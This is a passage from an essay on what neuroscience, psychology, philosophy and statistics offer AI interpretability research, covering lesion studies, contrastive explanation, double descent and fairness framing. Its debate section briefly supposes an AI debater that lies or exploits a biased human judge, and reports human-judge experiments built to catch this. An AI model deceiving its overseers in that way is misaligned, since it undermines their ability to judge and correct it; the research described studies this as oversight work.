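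What statisticians can add depends on the job. Any competent researcher can learn in an afternoon to correct for multiple comparisons and run 20 random networks. Brain imaging suggests that the difficulty is getting people to do it. The corrections were already well known in that field when Science News quoted the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher as saying of it that "many of the published findings are unlikely to replicate". A conference that rejects papers without a null model would probably do more to solve this problem than a hundred new collaborations.

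However, nobody has a method to borrow yet for working out which interpretability tasks are identifiable. A researcher would have to prove, for a given kind of network, which experiments are enough to separate the competing explanations and how many runs they would take. Statisticians have solved comparable problems for models with hidden variables, and computer scientists such as Judea Pearl have solved them for cause and effect. Statisticians could contribute most to interpretability by working on this problem, but neither Su nor the Royal Statistical Society asks them to.

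## What do neuroscience, psychology and philosophy offer interpretability?

Neuroscientists also need experiments that distinguish between competing explanations, because two parts of a brain can often do the same job. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. These results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this, just as switching off one unit in a neural network reveals little if another unit does the same thing.

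Psychology and philosophy help less with designing such experiments. Psychologists study what people accept as an explanation, and philosophers try to clarify what people claim when they give one.

### Brain science on a computer chip

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody has the brain's design to compare the results with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The Apple I computer used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical one. Another team had already photographed the chip and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

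Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied the first ten seconds of each game. To imitate brain damage, they jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

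No transistor on the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong, so it would be a mistake to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, which adds binary digits. Suppose that only Pitfall needs a certain kind of addition before it draws its first picture. Breaking a transistor in the adder that does it would keep only Pitfall from drawing that picture, although any other game might need the same adder a minute later.

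Other standard methods also found patterns that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in areas of the chip rose and fell in rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between areas correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

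An electrical engineering student could explain that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, does some arithmetic or moves a number, and goes on to the next instruction. None of the methods produced an explanation nearly this good, even with 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of simulation.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons. Each game used many parts of the chip at once, so a lesion could not show what any one part did. Making the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, would have been more informative. The chip is also built in levels, with transistors forming logic gates and gates forming adders, but the methods were not designed to find these levels. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, because someone who knows what an adder is can search for one.

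The methods failed on a chip that was simpler than a brain and fully open to experiment, which is a good reason to distrust them where nobody can check the answer. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a microprocessor to a brain. Damaged brains can also reorganise, unlike the chip.

### Choosing the right units to remove

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that neuroscientists who study people have to rely on accidental brain damage or on magnetic stimulation of large areas. Interpretability researchers have full access to a neural network, but Jonas and Kording had full access to the chip too. The bigger advantage is that interpretability researchers can easily give a language model two inputs that differ in one respect, which comes close to isolating a single operation.

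For example, a researcher can give the model "86 + 15 =" and then "86 + 16 =", and copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from 101 towards 102, the unit helps to determine the answer. This technique, called activation patching, avoids a problem with setting a unit to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing a unit can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to that unit's function.

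*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a brain-scanning method called a localizer works on AI models. A localizer finds the brain areas used for a mental ability by comparing brain activity during two similar tasks, only one of which uses that ability. To find the areas used for thinking about other minds, researchers compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For example, a man might think his keys are still in a drawer after they have been moved, or a photograph might still show them there. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves what someone thinks.

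The team gave ten stories of each kind to 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images. They also gave the models hard and easy sums, to find units for mathematical reasoning. They then set the most responsive 1% of units to zero and measured how much worse the model did on separate tests. As controls, they repeated this with the least active 1% and with random units.

The method failed, because removing the most responsive units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than removing the control units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units reduced accuracy the most. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, removing the units chosen with sums reduced accuracy more than removing those chosen with stories about beliefs. Without the controls, a fall in accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that the method worked.

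A year later, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got a much better result with another way of choosing units. They used 46 tasks in four groups, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of inputs like the two sums above, and gave every unit the score

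score = (a₁ − a₂) × g

where a₁ and a₂ are the unit's activations on the two inputs and g is the slope of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activation. A unit that goes from 2.0 on the first input to 1.5 on the second and has a slope of 3 scores 1.5. A unit that changes ten times as much but has a slope of zero scores nothing. A localizer would probably choose the second unit, because it measures only how strongly a unit responds.

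Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of units with the highest scores for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same group, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other groups. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the group and 2.0% outside it. Setting the units to zero gave similar results, so zeroing probably does not explain why Jamaa and colleagues failed. Jamaa and colleagues' choice of units is a more likely reason, though the two teams also used different tests.

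The hypothesis in this study came from neuroscience, and interpretability researchers had already developed the scoring method. The match with the brain is still tentative, because for many of the 46 tasks nobody has measured brain activity. Hanna and colleagues had also found that different grammar tasks mostly used different parts of a model, although the parts used for one grammar task worked better on another grammar task than on a reasoning task.

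### What a lesion cannot show

A successful lesion shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region. If they destroy the region instead, the birds soon sing again. Silencing the region suddenly had disrupted other regions, which could recover. Neural networks can also partly make up for a missing part, as in the hydra effect.

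Even a striking symptom can be misleading about its cause. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of attention heads whose removal would make a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier words. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. Restoring a single head usually ended the resemblance to aphasia, but 80% of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13% were like normal speech. If removing the heads had simply removed a language module, one would expect restoring part of it to improve the model's speech.

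Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation a part performs, then predict what disturbing it should and should not change. This is good advice, but it requires an idea of what the operation might be. Neuroscience offers ways to test such ideas but is less helpful for coming up with them, as the microprocessor study showed.

### One loan, two explanations

A correct description of a mechanism may still be useless to the person who asked for it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought most AI researchers did not know about this research. His main findings include that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

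Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = income + 5 × years in job − 2 × debt

where income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. Maria earns £40,000, has been in her job for two years and owes £12,000. Her score is 40 + 10 − 24, or 26, so the bank refuses her.

She might ask why the bank refused her this year when it approved her last year. The answer is her debt. Last year she owed only £7,000 and had been in her job for one year, so she scored 40 + 5 − 14 = 31. Or she might ask why it refused her but approved her brother, who has the same debt and time in his job but earns £46,000. Then the answer is her income, because his higher income brings his score to 32. Both explanations of the refusal are true, but each answers only one of these questions.

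Miller calls explanations contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they do not say what. Miller and colleagues add in *Explainable AI* (2017) that such questions are often easier to answer, because you only need to know what differs between the two cases. Activation patching answers questions of this kind, such as why the model output 101 and not 102.

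The explanation about debt is also selective, because it leaves out Maria's extra year in her job, which raised her score by five points. And it is social, because a good explanation depends on what she already knows. If she knows that her debt has grown but thinks the bank doesn't count it, the useful fact is that every extra £1,000 of debt lowers her score by two points, whereas an auditor would want the whole formula. Miller also found that statistics alone make a poor explanation, so telling Maria that many people with her score fail to repay would probably not satisfy her.

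One popular method is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, Maria would have got the loan if she had owed £2,000 less. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) connects this method to Miller's account and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The smallest change to a picture that turns the network's answer from "rabbit" to "turtle" may be a pattern of dots too faint to see. A description of that change would be contrastive and true, but it would explain almost nothing to a person.

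Psychologists can find out which explanations people understand and accept, but these findings don't show whether an explanation is true of the model. Maria might be satisfied with an answer about her debt even if the bank's system also used her postcode. Checking that answer would require experiments on the model, which Miller's review does not cover.

### Can people tell who is right?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued that if developers train AI on human judgements, safety depends partly on how good those judgements are. They wanted psychologists to study whether people accept what is true, a harder question than what people accept. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that a lying system would find it hard to answer an honest opponent, but feared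 that a biased judge would reward whichever system exploited the bias.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played every part. In a trial game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge could not see the picture, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by drawing the liar into claims about smaller and smaller areas. A judge could also catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly, but this might not work on a machine. In an informal debate about computer science, a judge with no training in the subject misunderstood the question and believed the liar.

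Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out how good ordinary people are at judging debates, whether training helps, whether the skill carries over to new subjects, and whether groups do better than individuals. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work. Language models can now argue fluently, so the argument for using human debaters is mostly of historical interest, but the questions about human judges are still relevant.

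Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people about passages that the judge could see only through short quotations the debaters revealed. Judges chose the right answer more often than when they heard from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong one. Mistakes by the honest debater explained 46% of the errors in debates, and more skilled debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and more skilled advisers would probably cause more of these errors.

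Later experiments used AI debaters and people who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 helped people more than a single adviser did, but that people who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and ensured that about half the participants began with a false belief. People who judged alone chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, up from 41.3% before. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

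The debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when they voted, and they were right 65.3% of the time when votes were weighted by each voter's confidence. Talking the debate over with others did not improve accuracy, which answers one of Irving and Askell's questions.

No one in these experiments judged an explanation of what happens inside a model. The same design would suit tools that translate activations into text. Experimenters could show interpretability researchers a true and a false description of a small, fully understood network, and count how often they pick the true one. Psychologists know how to run that test, but someone else would have to supply the network and the true description.

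### Two meanings of "feature"

A description of a network can also be hard to test because nobody has said exactly what it means. For example, interpretability researchers often report finding a feature. Sometimes they mean something inside the network, such as a unit or a pattern of activations, and sometimes something in the input, such as a curve, a positive tone or the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the distinction philosophers draw between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that carries information, and the content is what the information is about. On a road map, the vehicle might be a blue line and the content a river.

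Suppose a pattern of activations appears when a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who calls it a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes one claim about the vehicle and another about the content, and either may be wrong. To test the content, the researcher could give the model passages about other bridges and other sights in San Francisco. If the pattern appears in 95 of 100 passages about the bridge and in 90 of 100 about the city's cable cars, it probably stands for San Francisco. To test the vehicle, the researcher could change parts of the pattern to see which ones affect the rest of the network.

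The distinction also clarifies whether two models have the same features. Both might represent the bridge, one with a single unit and the other with a pattern spread over hundreds of units. They would then share the content but not the vehicle. Two researchers who disagreed about whether the feature was the same might both be right, if one meant the content and the other meant the vehicle.

Philosophers cannot settle every such question, because they disagree about what gives an internal state its content. Some think it depends on what the state carries information about, and others on a similarity in structure between the states and the world. According to Williams and colleagues, Jacqueline Harding still turned some of these theories into advice on choosing probes and interventions for experiments, and argued that one method for removing information from activations cannot separate the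 intended content from confounding content.

### Is the call for philosophy too vague?

Work on introspection in language models is the best evidence that philosophers can change what researchers do. Early studies checked only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. But a model could produce accurate statements by drawing on general information about language models, without any access to its own states. The philosopher Robert Long pointed this out in 2023 and proposed ways to control for it. He then worked with interpretability researchers on a test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Jack Lindsey's later experiments at Anthropic drew on this research. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have since argued that Lindsey's results show a model detecting that someone has altered its internal state, but not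 identifying what the alteration was about.

Williams and colleagues also mention influential interpretability papers that cite philosophical work on causation. This is weaker evidence, partly because the cited work may not have influenced the research. Their list of philosophical sources also includes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, which suggests that people in other fields can do some of this work themselves. Williams and colleagues consider this objection, among others, and reply that doing the work well takes philosophical training and knowledge of debates that few machine learning researchers have read.

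The paper also answers the objection that its call might be too vague to act on. It recommends that researchers read more philosophy and ask philosophers to comment on drafts, and that philosophers learn enough about the technology to be useful. Laboratories should host visiting philosophers, and departments should supervise students jointly. Funders should offer grants that require mixed teams. Machine learning conferences should hold philosophy workshops and find reviewers who know philosophy.

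These suggestions are specific enough to carry out, but most would suit a collaboration between any two disciplines. They don't cover which problems most need a philosopher, or how a laboratory could tell whether the visit had been worthwhile. The introspection research is a better reply to the objection, because Long identified another explanation for the results and helped design an experiment that could rule it out. A laboratory could decide whether to invite a philosopher back by checking whether they had made this kind of contribution.

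## Why do researchers from different disciplines misunderstand one another?

A philosopher or physicist who is welcome in a laboratory may still disagree with people there about what counts as a good result. In the late 1970s, the statistician Leo Breiman told a prominent colleague about decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Breiman had used one to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether the compound contained chlorine, and it was right 95% of the time. The colleague first asked, "What's the model for the data?", but Breiman had no such model and didn't think he needed one.

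### Two cultures of statistics

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that takes in some variables and puts out others. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to what he called the data modelling culture, whose members assume a formula for the inside of the box, fit it to the data and draw conclusions from its coefficients. People in the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well.

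Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a formula describe the formula, and are true of nature only if the two are alike. Many formulas may fit the data equally well. Five variables can be chosen from 30 in about 140,000 ways, and several choices will often give nearly the same error but imply that different variables matter. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate, an early case of the identifiability problem.

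In one of several replies the journal printed, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a formula for rating borrowers that had 162 weights. Only one weight was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the textbook advice would have been to drop most of the others. Yet the formula slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a simpler formula on data from each of the next three years. An algorithmic modeller who called it excellent and a data modeller who called it a poor guide to why people repay loans could both be making a fair judgment.

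David Cox, one of the best-known statisticians of the twentieth century, disagreed with Breiman more sharply. He accepted that a black box might be best for flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts, where the future resembles the data. But people often want to know what will happen if they change something, such as how many fewer Americans would get cancer if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A good predictor can fail badly at this. The number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage quite well, but sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage.

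The statistician Bradley Efron wrote that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient". The post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but a doctor studying hepatitis also wants to understand the disease.

Breiman agreed with Cox about questions like the one on X-rays. He replied to Efron that a model that barely predicts anything is a poor guide to causes, and that it is best to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. Interpretability researchers now do roughly this with language models. The two sides were therefore closer than their labels suggest, but twenty years later the statistician Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still objected to "making prediction primary and explanation secondary".

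### What exists besides the data?

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024), the astrophysicist David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar describe a similar division between machine learning and natural science. In machine learning, they argue, a model is good if it performs well on data kept back from training, and in a sense only the data exist. An engineer will readily replace a 23-layer network with a 42-layer one, because nobody thinks the layers correspond to anything real. Physicists believe that forces, energies and quarks exist, although they cannot observe most of them directly, and they expect a theory to fit with other theories as well as with the data.

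Their best example is Edwin Hubble's discovery that the universe is expanding. It allowed astronomers to predict how much the light of a newly found galaxy would be shifted towards red, but few people would have cared about a neural network that made the same predictions. The discovery mattered because of what it revealed about the age and history of the universe.

Their other main example, Johannes Kepler, is less convincing. They say the older, Earth-centred system predicted the planets' positions just as accurately as Kepler's ellipses, and that scientists preferred the ellipses because they fitted other new ideas. But the tables Kepler published in 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones, which helped persuade astronomers.

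An accuracy figure reported honestly for one use can cause errors in another, even when both sides do their jobs properly. Suppose a network estimates the ages of stars with a random error of 10%, and also underestimates every age by 2%. The typical error for one star is √(10² + 2²), or 10.2%, so removing the 2% bias would hardly improve the network's score. An astronomer then averages the ages of 10,000 stars. The random errors mostly cancel, which leaves an uncertainty of 10% / √10,000, or 0.1%, but the 2% bias remains and is now 20 times as large as the stated uncertainty.

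Hogg and Villar still support using machine learning in science. For instance, astronomers who map the faint radiation left over from the early universe must remove the glow of the Milky Way, and a network can do this even if nobody understands its weights. Savannah Thais's complaint about an "empirical gap" in machine learning comes partly from the same difference in aims, since a builder who wants better predictions has less reason to test an explanation than a scientist who wants to understand a phenomenon.

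Some researchers think scientists ask for too much understanding. Eric Xing, a computer scientist, took this view in a 2024 panel discussion, published in full in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026). He pointed out that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins without the equations of molecular motion. If he pours a glass of water safely 100 times, he asked, does he have to present the equations of fluid dynamics each time?

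The answer is clearly no for pouring water. A statistician would add that 100 successes show only that the failure rate for similar glasses is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Cox's objection applies once someone changes the glass, and companies constantly put AI systems to new uses.

### Too many parameters

Xihong Lin, a biostatistician at Harvard, told the same panel that when ChatGPT came out she thought "it must be completely overfitting". It had far more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than she thought the sample could support. Her training gave her good reason to expect overfitting.

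Overfitting means learning the accidents of the training data as if they were part of the pattern. Suppose y equals x, but a researcher's measurements are slightly off, giving 0, 1.2, 1.8 and 3 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, passes close to the points and predicts 3.9 at x = 4, where the right answer is 4. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it passes through all four points exactly, but it predicts 6 at x = 4.

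Lin later learned about double descent, which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) made famous in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment they trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept increasing the number of adjustable weights. Errors on new images first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. The errors peaked at 10,000 weights, when the network could only just fit every training image and was useless on new ones. With more weights the errors fell again, eventually below their earlier minimum.

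A model with more weights than it needs can fit the data without extreme values, provided the training method prefers small weights, as it did in this experiment. Suppose there is one training case, whose correct output is 1, and the model multiplies a single feature by a weight. If the feature is 0.1, the weight has to be 10, and a new case with a feature of 1 gets a prediction of 10. If the model also has a second feature, which is 1 in the training case, many pairs of weights fit. The smallest pair is about 0.1 and 1, which gives a prediction of about 1.1 for a new case in which both features are 1.

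Some outsiders had known about this for decades. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1989 physics paper in *Europhysics Letters* that showed the effect in experiments, and another from 1990 that derived it mathematically in a special case. A statistician who had read the 1989 paper would have been less surprised by the curve Belkin and colleagues reported, although they went further by finding the effect in two-layer neural networks and in collections of decision trees.

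In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024), who says the new results puzzled her too, offers one reason why statisticians missed double descent, in which a model's prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gains weights. Statistics textbooks often dealt with predicting new measurements at the same values of x as before. At those points, a model that fits the old data perfectly repeats the old measurements, so its error is the same however many weights it has and cannot fall a second time. Double descent can appear only when the model has to predict at new values of x, which is what machine learning researchers usually test.

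*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that decades-old mathematical tools can explain double descent. One of them limits a model's error on new data using its training error and how small a file the trained model can be compressed into. A huge network may compress well, so its number of weights is a poor measure of its complexity. Wilson thinks researchers overlooked this work and calls for "bridging" the communities involved.

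It is also doubtful that double descent explains ChatGPT. The second descent begins once a model fits its training data perfectly, and large language models usually do not come close to that. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical training error equivalent to assigning a probability of about 14% to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The paper also notes that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of computing power. Counted in tokens, then, there are more data than parameters. But tokens in the same document are not independent, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than documents. Whether Lin's premise was right therefore depends on what counts as one observation, which is a statistical question.

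Lin's expertise led her to ask a sensible question but expect the wrong answer, and anyone could check the answer by testing the model on new text. She concluded that statisticians should be more open-minded, and recalled that Cox himself had introduced a famous method for analysing survival times about ten years before anyone worked out the theory behind it. She also asked what population a model represents when its training data come from all over the internet. Double descent doesn't answer that question, which an engineer might never have thought to ask.

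### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Sometimes researchers appear to agree only because they use the same word. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, complain that physicists often use "interpretability", "explainability", "transparency" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. They propose using "interpretability" for understanding how a model's structure turns inputs into outputs, and "explainability" for connecting that structure to what scientists know about the subject. By their definition, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had the wrong value, because people could still follow the calculation.

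Suppose an astronomer and a machine learning researcher agree to build an interpretable network that estimates the masses of galaxies from pictures. The machine learning researcher traces the calculation, finds that the network computes a single number, u, from the pixels and outputs a mass of 3u + 2, and considers the job done. The astronomer asks what u is. If u measures how much of a galaxy's light comes from its centre, the astronomer can compare the formula with theories of how galaxies form. If u matches nothing astronomers know, the network is interpretable in the review's sense but not explainable, and the astronomer may feel cheated.

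Researchers disagree about what counts as interpretability. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used "interpretable" for models that people can understand because of how they are built, and "explainable" for attempts to explain a black box afterwards. By her definition, tracing the circuits of a trained transformer does not make it interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues would call the same work interpretability after the fact. Psychologists add another meaning when they ask whether the person receiving an explanation understands it.

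Different words can also make researchers seem to disagree when they agree. Gambhir and colleagues say that every scientific use of a model requires some interpretability or explainability, while Hogg and Villar say that scientists don't need to understand some parts of a project. But Gambhir and colleagues are willing to call a fast substitute for a simulation explainable if physicists know where it works and where it fails. Hogg and Villar also want scientists to check this, but they would call it testing.

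The new definitions still leave room for argument about systems such as AlphaFold. The review lists it as neither interpretable nor explainable, but adds in a footnote that biologists can partly explain its predictions, because the system uses evidence about which parts of a protein have evolved together. The definitions are useful mainly because they make people say which kind of understanding they want. A team could get most of this benefit by starting with one written question that its explanation must answer.

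### How much of the bail system should a fairness test cover?

Researchers in AI ethics may agree on what their terms mean and still disagree about what a problem includes. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli wrote *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) after conferences began asking for statements about the ethical effects of research, which led to angry arguments and even threats. They call the two sides atomists and holists. Atomists think scientists should establish facts and leave decisions about values to policymakers. Holists think facts and values can't be separated, and that people who understand a technology have a duty to look after those it affects. One of the three authors is mostly an atomist, one is mostly a holist, and the third is in between.

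The atomist can open with a good argument about bail. Suppose an algorithm estimates each defendant's chance of missing a court date. The law has to set a threshold above which a judge detains someone. If detaining a person who would have turned up is as bad as a missed hearing, the threshold should be 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold should be 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A data scientist can calculate the risk and let the legislature decide how bad each mistake is, without claiming any special authority over that decision.

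*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, describes what abstraction can leave out. The team included a lawyer, a sociologist and two computer scientists. Computer scientists often use abstraction, which means treating a program as a self-contained part with fixed inputs and outputs. A fairness researcher might therefore check only whether an algorithm used in detention decisions makes equally accurate predictions for two groups. This check would miss the judge's influence on who is detained, an omission that Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap.

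The algorithm can pass the fairness test even if the court treats the two groups differently. Suppose it rates 70 out of 100 defendants in each group as low-risk, with the same accuracy. If judges release 90% of the low-risk defendants in the first group but only 70% of those in the second, 63 people go home in the first group and 49 in the second.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes four other traps. An algorithm designed for one court may not suit another. A formula may not capture what people mean by fairness, which can include the chance to challenge a decision. Introducing the algorithm may change how judges behave. And a prediction may not be the best remedy. In New York, an experiment with people summoned for minor offences found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth. A team hired to predict who will miss court could easily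 overlook this remedy, because reminders don't require a prediction.

An atomist can accept much of this. How judges respond to a risk score and what effect a text message has are factual questions, which a researcher can study without taking a position on justice. The labels therefore combine two separate disagreements, one about how much of the system to study and one about who should choose the goals. Greene and colleagues make this worse by linking atomism with free markets and holism with feminism and postmodernism, since plenty of people who want to keep facts apart from values also want strict regulation of AI.

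The holist still has a point about the choice of what to study. A company that pays for a fairness test of its software will probably not ask whether the court should buy reminders instead. But a researcher who has to examine policing, poverty and the whole court system before publishing will publish very little. A reasonable compromise is to study at least the decision that the prediction is meant to influence, which here means counting who is released.

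Agreement on the facts is also less secure than the atomist might like. Greene and colleagues' example of something nearly all data scientists accept is that nobody can minimise both bias (systematic error) and variance (sensitivity to noise) at the same time. Curth has since shown that in some very simple cases, making a model less complex reduces both. Their example still stands, but the trade-off is less general than many data scientists learned.

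### Barriers built by insiders

Insiders can also make it harder for others to join in, sometimes without meaning to. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace how this happened within interpretability. Researchers working on language had been studying the insides of neural networks for years when a second community, with close ties to AI safety, formed around the term "mechanistic interpretability". The two groups had overlapping interests but separate histories and meeting places.

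Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic". In the narrowest technical sense, it describes research that makes causal claims about how a model works. More broadly, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to the newer interpretability community and its work, or to interpretability research as a whole. So if someone says that a probing study "isn't mechanistic", they may mean that it lacks a causal test, or only that the researchers are outside the newer community. Another experiment could address only the first criticism.

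Most people in both groups knew machine learning and studied similar models. If they could overlook each other's work, a neuroscientist or philosopher arriving later was even less likely to learn what others already knew.

Deborah Raji, the computer scientist who led the repeat test of face-analysis systems, makes a related criticism of teaching in *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021), written with Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei. After reviewing syllabuses and research on computing education, they concluded that many AI ethics courses reduce ethics to what computer scientists can do with their own tools and pay little attention to the humanities and social sciences. They argue that this encourages a myth of the "ethical unicorn", a technologist who can handle everything alone.

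Students in such a course might learn to compare a bail algorithm's errors across two groups and choose a fairness formula, without reading a criminologist or hearing from anyone who has been in jail awaiting trial. This is a useful skill, but they might leave thinking the formula was the ethical part of the problem, and later see no reason to invite a criminologist to a meeting. A course that made students aware of how much they don't know would avoid this, even with only a few readings from other fields.

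Disciplines have good reasons for some separation. A new field needs its own terms, because old ones carry assumptions that may not fit, and its own standards, because its members can't reopen every basic question in each paper. For example, Breiman describes how a new machine learning community formed in the mid-1980s around neural networks and decision trees. Its members were mostly young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, and they judged a method by how well it predicted. They would probably have made much slower progress if they had needed to satisfy statisticians who wanted a model for the data. Breiman was sceptical about neural networks when he went to his first NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in 1992, but the results changed his mind.

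The word "mechanistic" similarly distinguished attempts to find the steps of a computation from less reliable methods, such as saliency maps. Computer science teachers also have an excuse, because they may have only a few weeks to teach ethics, and their students may want something they can apply at work.

This defence justifies separate standards but not ignoring earlier work, and it is stronger for some standards than for others. Anyone with a better method could prove it on the machine learning community's test data, whatever their degree or vocabulary, which is how Breiman's own methods won respect there. But a newcomer who wants to do "mechanistic" research first has to find out which of the four meanings the reviewers have in mind.

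## What institutional obstacles do outside scientists meet?

Even after learning what reviewers mean by "mechanistic", a scientist from another field still needs a job that rewards the research, a grant to fund it, somewhere to publish it and a model to study, and may lack any of these. Several teams have tried to measure how separate the fields are by counting citations and co-authorships. Their numbers are useful, but some support weaker conclusions than the papers' abstracts suggest.

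### Who cites whom

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, to trace citations to and from AI research since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while later ones mostly cited mathematics and computer science. The team's summary, *evolution of AI*, adds that AI researchers came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

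A newer study seems to point the other way. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They measured the variety of disciplines connected to each paper by citations, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that belongs to discipline i. With logarithms to base 2, a paper that cites only one discipline scores 0. A paper that divides its citations equally between two disciplines scores 1, and one that divides them equally among four scores 2. For the literature that machine learning draws on, the average was about 1.9, against roughly 1.5 for the other four subfields. These averages hardly changed in 25 years, although the abstract says that reliance on outside disciplines has grown.

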